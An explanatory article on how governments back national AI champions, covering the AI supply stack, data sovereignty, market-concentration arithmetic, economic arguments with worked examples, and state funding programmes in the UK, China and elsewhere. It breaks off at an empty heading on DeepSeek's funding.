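# National AI champions: how states favour domestic AI providers, and the effects on competition and data sovereignty

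## What a national AI champion is and which markets it competes in

A national champion is a firm, usually private, that its government favours because it expects the firm to serve national aims as well as make a profit. In artificial intelligence (AI), the favoured firms make chips, run data centres, train language models or sell software built on those models. Their governments help them with grants, share purchases, contracts or rules that hold back foreign rivals. In 2018 the Chinese government officially named Baidu, Alibaba, iFlytek, Tencent and SenseTime as AI champions. Other governments more often speak of "sovereign AI", a phrase with a wider and less settled meaning.

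States backed national champions before AI. Between 1945 and 1975, French governments directed industry centrally, a policy known as *dirigisme*, and supported large domestic firms in sectors they considered strategic. One of these firms, the computer maker Bull, never displaced IBM.

Championing a firm is one form of industrial policy, which is government action meant to change the industries or firms a country has. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) distinguish it from other policy by the government's choice to promote one activity and, usually without admitting it, not another. Besides subsidies, the obvious tool, they count import protection, exemptions from regulation, and public supply of things that firms need, such as land or training. The help normally comes with conditions on who may apply or what the firm must later do.

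A government can pursue industrial policy without creating a national champion. The OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009), the record of a debate among competition officials, distinguishes the two and lists the usual ways to create or protect a champion: state aid, encouraging domestic mergers, and opposing foreign takeovers. India's AI programme shows how the two can overlap. Offering cheap computing power to any qualifying start-up is industrial policy, while supporting one company, Sarvam AI, to build a national language model is closer to championing.

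*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for when industrial strategy becomes protectionism. The test is whether a measure builds domestic capacity and leaves the market open to challenge, or discriminates against foreign providers and promotes champions. It is hard to apply to a contract that only domestic firms may win, because such a contract builds domestic capacity and also discriminates against foreign providers.

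### Four kinds of favoured provider

Mistral, a Paris company that trains language models (the systems behind chatbots), is mostly owned by private investors but sells to French public bodies. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes it as positioning itself as a publicly funded European alternative to the American companies, which makes it harder to tell whether the state is a customer or a patron. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) calls this kind of government purchasing "outsourced provision". Its main advantage is speed, since the government buys what already exists, but the government comes to depend on its contractors and may lose the expertise it needs to judge their work.

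HUMAIN is a state-owned company that Saudi Arabia launched through its sovereign wealth fund. TrendAI's *Building Sovereign AI* describes it as a "full-stack" venture, meaning it intends to sell everything from computing power to finished applications. Its plans include Arabic language models for regional and world markets. Sitaraman and Parek point out that such a company can make deals with foreign firms and recruit abroad in ways a ministry cannot. State ownership also means that the government regulates a market in which it owns a competitor.

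A private firm with a state shareholder falls between these two. The US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and expressed interest in more investments like it. Intel's managers still answer to other shareholders and sell in ordinary markets. But the government now gains when the share price rises, so it has a reason to care about Intel's sales that it did not have when it was only a customer.

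The last kind of champion is a public research model, which need not involve a company. Public programmes produced the language models SEA-LION in Singapore and TAIDE (Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine) in Taiwan. These are champions only in a loose sense, but they compete for users, and for the same staff and computing power as private laboratories. Sitaraman and Parek consider publicly funded research networks attractive for work with no clear route to profit, but see a weakness in the scale and long-term funding they need to rival private firms.

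Sitaraman and Parek studied nine governments and found that many used different approaches for different parts of the supply chain.

### The AI stack

That supply chain is the "AI stack", the layers of goods and services an AI product depends on. Sitaraman and Parek count four layers, starting with hardware. Tanner and colleagues begin lower down, with minerals and energy, and add networks and data. The layers matter for competition because each has its own sellers, buyers and prices.

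Raw materials and electricity, which trade as commodities, are at the bottom of the AI supply chain. According to Tanner and colleagues, China accounted for 60% of rare-earth mining in 2024 and has a near-monopoly in processing.

The chip industry contains several markets. Equipment makers sell the machines that print circuits on silicon. Manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC sell production capacity to companies that design chips but own no factories. These designers, chiefly Nvidia, sell the finished processors to whoever is building data centres. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and Taiwanese or South Korean companies manufacture them.

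Companies at the data-centre and cloud layer rent those processors out. Customers pay for hours of computing power ("compute"), for storage, and for the software that manages both. The largest sellers are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. A government with no chip industry can still back a company at this layer, since anyone with capital, land and electricity can buy processors and rent them out, as long as the exporting country allows the sale.

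At the model layer, some developers sell access to trained systems, typically charging by the amount of input and output text. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, and earn money, if at all, from hosting and support. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate that US firms developed over 70% of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that others build on.

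Applications are the part of AI that most people see. They include ChatGPT, Claude and programs that draft hospital discharge letters. Their makers sell subscriptions and licences, and many buy the underlying model from another company.

A country may therefore have a champion in one layer and none in the others. On Tanner and colleagues' map of strengths, Japan leads in chips, digital infrastructure, networks and software standards, but not in models or applications. On the same map, the European Union has leaders in every layer except chips, even though Europe relies on American cloud companies. This is probably because the ranking is based partly on where data centres are located, so a data centre in Frankfurt counts for Germany whoever owns it.

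AI companies may also depend on their competitors at other layers. A model developer may rent its servers from a foreign hyperscaler that sells a competing model. State support for that developer then adds a competitor in the model market and a customer for the hyperscaler's cloud business.

### What governments say they want

Governments usually cite security first when making the case for a national AI champion. A ministry that analyses military data on a foreign company's cloud has to worry about leaks and remote interference, as do operators of power grids and emergency services. A related fear is being cut off from foreign technology. US export controls on advanced chips showed other countries that supply can stop for political reasons. The rules can also change quickly. The Biden administration issued a new framework for chip exports in January 2025, and the Trump administration revoked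 it that May. Tanner and colleagues note that tariffs and the American threats over Greenland made allies question whether US technology in particular is dependable.

In 2026 a US order cut off foreign users of American models. According to Consensus Drift's newsletter essay *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, the order applied to allied institutions, reportedly including the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models. The essay suggests that the order may have pushed some countries to speed up their sovereignty plans and others to scale them back.

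The economic motive is that governments do not want their countries only to consume foreign AI while the profits and skilled jobs go elsewhere. Juhász and colleagues argue more formally that when one company's choice of supplier makes the whole country more or less secure, the company has no reason to consider that effect, and the government may have a reason to pay it to do so.

Language and culture matter most where the leading models serve people badly. SEA-LION is meant partly to avoid what its backers saw as a "West Coast American bias". TAIDE gives Taiwan an alternative to Chinese models that must adhere to "core socialist" values. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces the push for domestic models in Taiwan and South Korea to how dominant firms' models had answered politically charged questions. Some governments also expect a domestic AI industry to give them more influence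 when others write the international rules.

These motives call for different things. A public body can address the language problem by adapting an open-weight model, without a national chip. Protecting against a cut-off requires machines that keep running without foreign permission. The economic aim requires a company that can win customers abroad, which a research model may never do. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, adds that a policy can help one goal while harming another. For example, strict rules on keeping data at home may give a regulator more power but weaken security.

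### How sovereign is sovereign AI?

In the strict sense, sovereign AI is AI that a state, or those it trusts, can run and control without a foreign government's consent. Stanford HAI's researchers distinguish a "harder" sense, in which every component is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which the government keeps some control and bargaining power over its dependencies. They consider the hard version unfeasible for most countries, and warn that the soft one can create a false sense of security because vendors keep the leverage. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) uses the softer sense, asking only for "sufficient operational autonomy" over data, compute, model adaptation and safety controls.

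Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, turn the idea into a number. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N), the last meaning how well the systems reflect local languages and values. Then they take a weighted average:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N, where the weights add up to 1.

With equal weights, a country that scores 1 on data and norms, 0.8 on models and 0 on compute gets S = 0.7, a fairly high score for a country that could not run its models if foreign suppliers withdrew. The formula reduces this problem a little because M rises when data and compute are both strong, but an average still lets one pillar make up for another. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) assumes instead that losing control at one layer limits control at every layer above it. This weakest-link view is the better guide for a government that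 fears being cut off, though the average misleads less if the government mainly wants models that work well in a language such as Estonian or Tamil.

After mapping the AI stack, Tanner and colleagues reach the related conclusion that almost no country can control every layer. They see the practical course as "managed interdependence", which means choosing suppliers and partners so that no single one can do too much harm. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to the Brookings Institution, one of the two bodies behind the study. This does not change the supply-chain facts, but readers may fairly consider it when weighing the advice to keep buying abroad.

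Sellers use the word "sovereignty" even more loosely. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (July 2026) examined products from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI. The journalist Wright (2026) reports that it found such products can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate dependence on these companies".

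### Where data sit and who can reach them

Three terms about data are often confused. Data residency means that data are stored in a given country, whoever controls them. Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process data within a country. Data sovereignty is a stricter condition, under which only the chosen jurisdiction's law and authorities can compel access to the data or interrupt the service.

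A German hospital might keep its patient records in a Frankfurt data centre run by an American company. The records would have German residency, and the arrangement would satisfy any localisation law requiring the hospital to store them in Germany. But the hospital would not have data sovereignty, because a US court or agency may be able to use the 2018 CLOUD Act to order the company to hand over data it controls, and the US government could tell the company to stop serving the hospital. Singh and Sengupta make the general point that localisation does not prevent foreign entities from accessing and managing the data.

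Moving the records to a German-owned company in the same city removes the American owner, but perhaps not the American software. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* distinguishes legal sovereignty, which is formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, which is the practical ability to see what the system is doing and act on it. If the German company cannot maintain its cloud software without a supplier in Seattle, it has legal sovereignty but only partial operational sovereignty. A hospital that asks an AI model to summarise a record also sends the text to wherever the model runs, which may not be where the record is stored.

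### Measuring concentration

Whether favouring a domestic firm makes a market more or less competitive is partly a matter of arithmetic. Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three firms hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero.

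US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. The Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, gives the example that a market of five equal firms scores 2,000 and one of six equal firms scores 1,667. If a merger adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume it is unlawful, though the firms can try to rebut the presumption. The increase is twice the product of the merging firms' shares, so a merger of the 30% and 20% firms above would add 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200 points. The 1,800 threshold is a convention that the agencies adopted in 1982, raised in 2010 and restored in 2023. The Trump administration decided to keep the 2023 guidelines, according to the law firm Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025).

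State favour can raise or lower the HHI. If a government helps a new domestic firm take 10 points of share from the leader in the three-firm market, the shares become 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the HHI falls from 3,800 to 3,000. If it instead bars the leader because it is foreign, and the other two firms absorb its customers in proportion to their size, the shares become 60 and 40, and the HHI rises to 5,200.

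A company's market share depends on how the market is defined. The same company might hold a ministry's entire AI budget, 5% of its country's model sales and a negligible share of the world's. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, also doesn't reflect who supplies whom. Six domestic model companies of equal size would score 1,667, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, even if all six rented their servers from the same hyperscaler.

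## Economic arguments for and against backing a domestic AI firm

To justify backing a domestic AI firm, a government needs a reason to expect a better result than the market would produce alone. Economists have proposed four: a young firm's costs may fall as it gains experience, a subsidy may shift profits from a foreign rival, the firm's knowledge may spread to nearby firms, and a domestic supplier may keep operating when a foreign one stops. Most of the dispute is over whether the AI industry meets the conditions these arguments require.

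### Infant industry

Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, argued in 1791 that American manufacturers needed tariffs until they could match the costs of established foreign producers. In general form:

1. A firm's costs fall as it gains experience and grows.
2. A new domestic firm cannot yet match foreign firms that started earlier.
3. With temporary help it would catch up, and the later gains would exceed the cost of helping.
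4. Private investors will not pay for the wait.
5. So the government should help until the firm has caught up.

A bank or venture fund could in principle carry a firm that will be profitable in ten years, but Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nobody will build a refinery for gallium, a metal used in chips, if the dominant supplier can cut its price below cost until the newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese material appeared. China now produces 99% of it and has two decades of processing experience that a new refinery would lack.

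Even where investors are reluctant to fund a domestic AI firm, protecting it may cost the country more than it gains. Suppose protection costs €100 million a year for five years, and the established firm then brings the country €80 million a year for ten. The country spends €500 million and gains €800 million, but the gains come later. Discounted at 10% a year, the costs are worth €379 million today and the gains €305 million, so the country loses. If the firm takes eight years to catch up instead of five, the costs also reach €800 million, and the country makes no profit even without discounting.

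*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes the cost structure of foundation models. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, has a large fixed cost. Adapting the model to a particular use adds a smaller one, and running it costs little. A new lab's main handicap is therefore that it has fewer customers over which to spread the cost of training. In a small country, years of practice behind a trade barrier do not remove that handicap.

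On the other hand, followers have caught up quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen labs had passed the original version. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three 17 months after its founding. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough, but the amount keeps rising. They cite an estimate that spending on computing power for leading systems grew about threefold a year, and another that computing power for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. If that growth continued, the cost three years later would be about $3.8 billion, and a subsidy large enough to pay for the 2023 model would cover about 3% of its successor.

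They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a lab with better internal models can use them to write code and do research, and so build the next model faster than its rivals. If this effect is strong, a lagging firm falls further behind even with state support.

The infant-industry argument is stronger for refining, and for modest aims such as a competent tax-office assistant in the country's own language, than for a race with the largest labs. The quality such an assistant needs stays fixed while the cost of reaching it falls. OpenAI, for example, cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months. A government that wants a frontier model has no obvious date for ending its support.

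### Strategic trade and the subsidy game

James Brander and Barbara Spencer developed a different argument, known as strategic trade theory, in the early 1980s. "Strategic" here means that each firm's best choice depends on what its rivals do. The argument assumes that a few firms earn unusually high profits in a world market, that a government can commit to a subsidy before those firms decide, and that the subsidy makes a foreign rival withdraw or shrink. If the domestic firm's extra profits exceed the cost of the subsidy to taxpayers, the country gains.

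*Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) illustrates the idea with an aircraft that either Boeing or Airbus could build, entirely for export to other countries. The world market has room for only one producer. The table lists Boeing's profit first and Airbus's second.

| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | −5, −5 | 100, 0 |
| Boeing stays out | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

If Boeing has a head start, it builds, and Airbus stays out to avoid losing 5. Suppose Europe now promises Airbus a subsidy of 10 if it builds, whatever Boeing does. Airbus would then earn 5 alongside Boeing (−5 + 10) or 110 alone (100 + 10). Since staying out earns nothing, Airbus builds in either case. Boeing can see this and stays out, because building would now lose it 5. Airbus earns 110, of which European taxpayers paid 10, so Europe is 100 better off.

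The promise of a subsidy has to be believable, because Boeing would build anyway if it expected the next European government to cancel the money. The result also depends on Boeing being unable to make a profit if both firms build. Macmillan's *High-Technology Export Subsidies*, a textbook chapter, changes that assumption by giving Boeing lower costs, so that it earns 5 if Airbus also builds and 125 if Airbus does not. Boeing now builds whatever Europe does. With a subsidy of 25, Airbus enters and makes 20, so Europe loses 5, the same amount Airbus would have lost by entering without the subsidy. A larger subsidy would not help, because taxpayers pay every extra euro that Airbus receives.

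America can also subsidise its firm. If both governments offered 10 in Krugman's original game, both firms would build, and each country would lose 5. *Strategic trade policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) uses a second game, in which both firms are profitable without help and the governments choose whether to subsidise exports. The numbers are each country's profit after paying for its subsidy, with Europe's first.

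| | US subsidises | US does not |
|---|---|---|
| Europe subsidises | 10, 10 | 35, 5 |
| Europe does not | 5, 35 | 25, 25 |

If America does not subsidise, Europe earns 35 by subsidising and 25 by not subsidising. If America does, Europe earns 10 by subsidising and 5 by not subsidising. Europe therefore subsidises whatever America does, and America does the same, so each earns 10 when both could have earned 25. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the main theoretical case for trade agreements that limit subsidies. Airlines benefit from the subsidies because the extra aircraft push prices down.

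Today's aircraft industry looks more like these later cases than the first. Baldwin and Krugman date Europe's first commercial success with Airbus to the late 1970s, after years of government support. Boeing stayed in the market, and both it and Airbus have received public support.

AI model companies fit the original example poorly. OpenAI and Google sell worldwide, and would be unlikely to stop because one European country subsidised a competitor. It is also unclear how much profit there is to capture. Korinek and Vipra judged in 2024 that the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. When firms compete this closely on price, the policy advice can reverse. A subsidised firm cuts its price, its rival cuts too, and both earn less, so the country might do better to tax its exporter. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman identified this limit on Spencer and Brander's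 theory in 1986, and Spencer and Brander accept it.

Akimitsu's figures for 2026 also suggest that the large profits are in the chip supply chain rather than in AI models. The HHI for model usage is about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms. For high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, it is 4,174, or between two and three equal firms, and for the machines that print the most advanced chips it is 10,000, which means a single firm. The usage figure comes from one service that lets developers switch between models, so it probably understates concentration among ordinary users, who switch less. Even so, a government seeking monopoly profits has more reason to look at chips than at AI models.

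Supporters of a model champion can answer that today's thin profits are temporary. Search engines and social networks also began with many loss-making entrants, and a few survivors then earned a great deal. Korinek and Vipra think foundation models could follow the same path because training costs are rising and users are slow to switch, although chatbot users gain little directly from other people joining. If a few firms do come to dominate, a subsidy now might help a domestic firm become one of them. But part of the profit could go abroad. By 2024 Mistral's investors included Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce, Samsung and IBM. France would still gain tax revenue and wages from a successful Mistral, which Spencer and Brander count as a national gain.

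### Skills and suppliers

A firm that trains engineers, or discovers what does not work, loses some of the value when its staff leave and competitors copy what it has learned. It will therefore invest less in this work than would be best for the country. A subsidy can make sense if the knowledge is valuable and stays in the country, and if the money would not have produced more of it elsewhere.

Technical knowledge is hard to keep within one country. Krugman notes that a company can take apart a foreign product as easily as a domestic one, so most of this knowledge crosses borders. But knowledge that people pass on in person stays local, which he thinks explains Silicon Valley. Most AI labs shared their findings on model design quite freely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They have shared less since, so more of the knowledge now moves with the people who have it. According to Korinek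 and Vipra, new labs often have to pay a premium to hire from the leaders, and researchers favour employers with plenty of computing power. A well-equipped domestic lab might therefore keep people who would otherwise move to California.

A champion that publishes its model's weights, as Mistral has often done, gives the model away to users everywhere. That may be good for the world, but it weakens the argument that the country funding the model gets the benefit. Domestic suppliers also gain less if the champion buys American chips and rents American cloud services.

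Korinek and Vipra point out that it takes years to train people who can build frontier models, so their number can hardly rise in the short run. A subsidy for a domestic firm may therefore mostly raise their salaries, or draw them away from hospitals, manufacturers and universities. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry had already risen from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

Maloney and Nayyar (2017), in *Industrial Policy, Information, and Government Capacity*, argue that economists have made a more convincing case for support open to all sectors than for backing particular products. For AI, this would favour university places and shared computers over grants to one lab. Juhász and colleagues reply that many public inputs cannot be neutral, since a power line to a data centre, for example, does little for a steelworks. They also describe cases in which two investments would be profitable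 only if both were made. A data-centre builder may want a model company as an anchor customer before starting construction, while the model company is waiting for the data centre. A government could bring the two together, or guarantee the loans, without paying a subsidy if both succeed.

### Insurance against losing supply

Here supporters can accept that the domestic model is worse and more expensive, and still argue for it:

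1. A foreign government or company may cut off the AI that a country relies on.
2. The damage would be large, and would spread well beyond the companies that chose the supplier.
3. A domestic system would keep working and prevent much of the damage.
4. The damage prevented, multiplied by the chance of a cut-off, exceeds the yearly cost of keeping the system.
5. So the country should pay for it.

The US order in 2026 that cut off foreign users of American models shows that the risk of losing access is real. Akimitsu distinguishes between losing an input and paying more for it. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise barely matters, whereas a halt in deliveries can stop production. Private buyers also tend to ignore the harm an outage does to others, such as the shops whose payments fail when a bank's system stops.

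The comparison itself is simple. If a precaution costs *m* a year, the chance of a cut-off in any year is *p*, and the damage that would still occur is *L*, then

expected yearly cost = m + p × L.

The numbers below are invented. In this example, a cut-off would do €20 billion of damage to an unprepared country. The yearly cost of a champion includes the subsidy and the work lost because its tool is weaker.

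| Precaution (€ million) | Yearly cost | Damage in a cut-off | Expected cost, 2% risk | Expected cost, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Open-weight model kept ready on local machines | 50 | 10,000 | 250 | 1,050 |
| Champion that runs independently | 300 | 4,000 | 380 | 700 |
| Champion that rents a foreign cloud | 300 | 12,000 | 540 | 1,500 |

At a risk of 2% a year, the independent champion is slightly better than doing nothing, but the stored model is much cheaper. The champion becomes the better choice once the risk passes about 4%. At low risk, a champion that runs on a rented foreign cloud is the worst option, because it costs as much as the independent one and fails in many of the same emergencies as the foreign service. A government making this argument should therefore be able to explain which foreign suppliers its champion could operate without.

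Nobody knows the true probability, and it could rise suddenly in a war or trade dispute, when it would be too late to train a model. Countries may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss, as householders do when they insure against fire. The formula also leaves out that a working alternative may make a threat less useful to whoever is considering it. A stockpile, which Akimitsu recommends for some minerals, may have the same effect. A country cannot stockpile a cloud service, but it can keep chips and a downloaded model, although both go out of date.

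### What can go wrong

Officials would need detailed information to apply these arguments well. In the aircraft game, raising Boeing's profit in a shared market from −5 to 5 turns Europe's gain of 100 into a loss of 5, and no ministry could estimate a foreign company's future profits that closely. Krugman adds that spillovers leave no written record. He asked whether a dollar of semiconductor research brings ten cents of outside benefit or ten dollars, and answered that nobody really knew. The government must also judge what the money and engineers would have achieved in another industry.

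Favoured firms will try to supply the missing information themselves. A €200 million subsidy costs each of 50 million taxpayers €4, so few of them will lobby against it, while the company that would receive it has a strong reason to lobby for it. In 1987 Krugman argued for keeping free trade as a rule of thumb because a simple rule is easier to defend against lobbyists. Juhász and Lane are more hopeful in *The Political Economy of Industrial Policy* (2024). They call their account "not fatalist" because policymakers who understand the political problems can work on them.

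Juhász and colleagues argue that governments do not need to choose successful companies every time, as long as they can stop supporting the ones that fail. The US Energy Department guaranteed loans to the solar company Solyndra, which failed, and to Tesla, which became enormous. A national AI champion is harder to drop than one company in a large portfolio, especially after ministers have presented it as proof of the country's independence. Its managers can also keep saying that the next model will catch up with competitors. When the standard for success changes every few months, support can easily continue after it has stopped serving its purpose, which is a reason to set the test and the end date before the first payment.

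Backing a domestic firm may also leave users with a weaker tool. If the domestic model saves each of 100,000 officials half an hour less a week than a better one would, they lose 2.25 million hours over 45 working weeks. At €40 an hour that is €90 million a year, which will not appear in the budget as a subsidy. The loss would be smaller for routine work, where an older model may do just as well. But one general model can serve many industries, so a rule that pushes the whole economy towards a worse one spreads the loss across them.

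Fixed costs are a further problem for small countries. A model that costs €1 billion to train costs €10 a head if 100 million people use it, and €100 a head if 10 million do. Ten such countries each training their own would spend €10 billion on work that one shared model could do for €1 billion plus the cost of adapting it. Krugman described the same problem in European telephone equipment in the 1980s, when governments bought from national suppliers and none reached an efficient size.

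Some duplication may be worth paying for, since a single shared supplier would have no rival to keep its prices down. Korinek and Vipra discuss other ways to keep the market open, including public training data, common technical standards that make switching easier, and open-source development. None of these requires a government to choose a firm. They would do less for a country mainly worried about losing access to foreign AI, unless it also had its own computers to run the open models.

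## Public money, state shareholdings and subsidised computing power

A government can back a domestic AI firm by giving it a grant, lending it money, buying its shares, owning it outright or letting it use public computers cheaply. These instruments divide the risks and gains differently between taxpayers and the firm, and most national programmes mix several of them.

### What the state gives and what it gets

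A firm does not have to repay a grant, but it usually promises something in return, such as a dataset that other researchers may use. Between April and June 2026 the UK offered grants for AI datasets and automated laboratories, worth $1.3 million to $12 million each according to the US International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026). Grants suit work whose benefits spread to other firms, but officials may pay for something the recipient would have done anyway, and taxpayers get no share of any profit.

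A state that makes or guarantees a loan hopes to get its money back, but it bears much of the loss if the borrower fails and earns only interest or a fee if the borrower succeeds. Suppose a government lends £10 million to each of ten start-ups. If eight fail and repay nothing, and the other two each repay their loan with £2.5 million of interest, the government recovers £25 million of its £100 million. If it had bought shares instead, and one survivor had grown eightfold in value and the other twofold, it would have recovered everything. Loans work better for data centres, which can earn rent to repay them, although the chips inside lose value quickly. In 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance the firm's computing infrastructure. Zhang (2026) recounts in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* that the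 remark caused controversy because the public would have carried the risk of a private expansion.

Buying shares gives the state part of any gain, and sometimes votes and inside information. Choosing the firms is difficult because the most promising start-ups can raise private money and may not want a government as a shareholder. The state can therefore end up with the ones that other investors refused. A state shareholder also has a financial interest in a firm that it regulates.

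Full or majority ownership, as at Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, lets a government decide what the firm builds and block a foreign takeover. It also leaves the government with the losses and without outside investors to signal that a project has gone wrong. Some Gulf companies therefore mix state and foreign capital. G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose shareholders include the state investor Mubadala, accepted a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024 and gave it a board seat.

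Subsidised computing power is the most specific to AI of these instruments. The state buys or rents the processors (GPUs) that train models and lets selected firms use them free or below the market price. Firms backed by the UK's Sovereign AI fund can receive up to 1 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is enough to run 1,000 processors day and night for six weeks, and would be worth £2 million at an assumed cloud price of £2 per GPU hour. This could pay for adapting an existing model or training a small specialised one, but the computing for a leading model already cost more than $100 million in 2023.

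The government still owns the machine, so it can give the computing time to another firm if the first one fails. The government also has to replace the processors every few years to keep the machine useful, and most of that money goes to Nvidia.

### The main programmes

The sums below are what governments announced at the start of each programme. They cover different periods and different things, so they show scale but are a poor basis for ranking.

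| Programme | Announced | Public money | What the state gives | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Sovereign AI | April 2026 | £500 million ($675 million) | Share purchases, grants, supercomputer time, help with visas | Small stakes, and a first option on later funding rounds of some firms |
| China's national AI fund | January 2025 | 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Share purchases over a 13-year life | Mostly small stakes, with special terms in DeepSeek |
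| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | May 2025 | Capital from the sovereign wealth fund; no single programme budget | Money for data centres, models and applications | Control as owner |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 2020 | Government research budget | Staff and computing power for the Falcon language models | Ownership of the laboratory |
| IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years | Processors at reduced rent, support for model developers | Cheaper computing for Indian firms, models for Indian languages |
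| Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | December 2024 | Up to C$2 billion (about $1.4 billion) | Public supercomputers, help with data centres and computing bills | Computing capacity in Canada |
| Japan's GENIAC | February 2024 | Set round by round | Part of the computing bills of chosen model developers | Domestic models, and know-how that participants share |
| EU AI gigafactories | February 2025 | Planned fund of €20 billion (about $21 billion) | Part of the cost of a few very large computing sites | A share of the computing time |

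India, Canada, Japan and the EU mainly pay for computing power, partly because training is expensive and partly because funding machines that many firms can use is easier to defend than a gift to one company. Someone still has to decide which firms get computing time, and South Korea does this through an elimination contest between model developers. Public money for computing can also go abroad quickly. Canada promised up to C$240 million to its leading model developer, Cohere, to pay for computing in a new Canadian data centre, and Cohere chose the American company CoreWeave to run it.

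### The UK's small stakes

The UK Government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* presents the fund as a way to make Britain "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". The fund works more like a venture capital firm than a ministry. Its chair, James Wise, told Tech.eu, in *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026), that the companies it backs must have the potential to be "a huge commercial success". Some private investors had predicted the fund would be slow and bureaucratic.

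The fund helped seven start-ups at its launch but bought shares in only one, the infrastructure company Callosum. Five others signed "right of first refusal" deals, which Quantum Zeitgeist's *UK Launches £500M AI Fund, Backs First 7 Startups* describes as an initial option to invest in future funding rounds. The fund can give such a company free computing time now and see how it does before investing, but it will have to pay more for the shares if the company has done well.

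By May the fund had also invested in Ineffable Intelligence, which works on new learning algorithms, and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). Isomorphic is an odd choice for a sovereignty programme, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, founded it. The UK Government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* reports that the chip designer OLIX later became the fifth company to sell shares to the fund.

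The fund does not publish what it pays. It told EMEA Finance, in *The UK government bets big on AI*, that a typical investment is around £1 million to £10 million. OLIX is a private company worth at least $1 billion, so a £10 million holding would be little more than 1% of it. A shareholder of that size cannot stop a sale to an American buyer or keep the engineers in Britain. The stakes may still help a young company attract other investors, and the fund could do well financially, but taxpayers will have trouble judging whether it does while the prices remain unpublished.

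### China's national fund

Ma and Tan (2025) reported in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* that China's industry and finance ministries jointly set up the national AI fund. Nearly all the money came from the third phase of the country's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund.

China's 60 billion yuan national AI fund has spent slowly, as far as outsiders can tell. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a tally of investments by three state funds, found about 16 holdings in company registers and news reports. The traceable payments came to roughly 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund's total, 21 months after it began. An industry ministry official who described the fund's progress in October 2026 named no companies. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) lists only three disclosed direct investments. The fund put about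 980 million yuan into DeepSeek, joined a funding round for Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and paid 1.4 billion yuan for 1.14% of Kling AI, Kuaishou's video-generation business.

The national fund is a small part of Chinese state investment. The state-owned operator China Mobile has its own 26 billion yuan fund, and about three quarters of its 58 investments are in AI, quantum computing and robotics. Guangzhou launched a 20 billion yuan AI fund in April 2026 (Song, 2026, *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*). Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* calculates that central and local government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries, including AI, over a decade. It also finds that these funds tended to choose firms that had produced less software than those private investors chose, and that the firms grew faster afterwards. Growing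 quickly is easier from a small base, so the result does not show whether the money caused the growth.

### Who paid for DeepSeek

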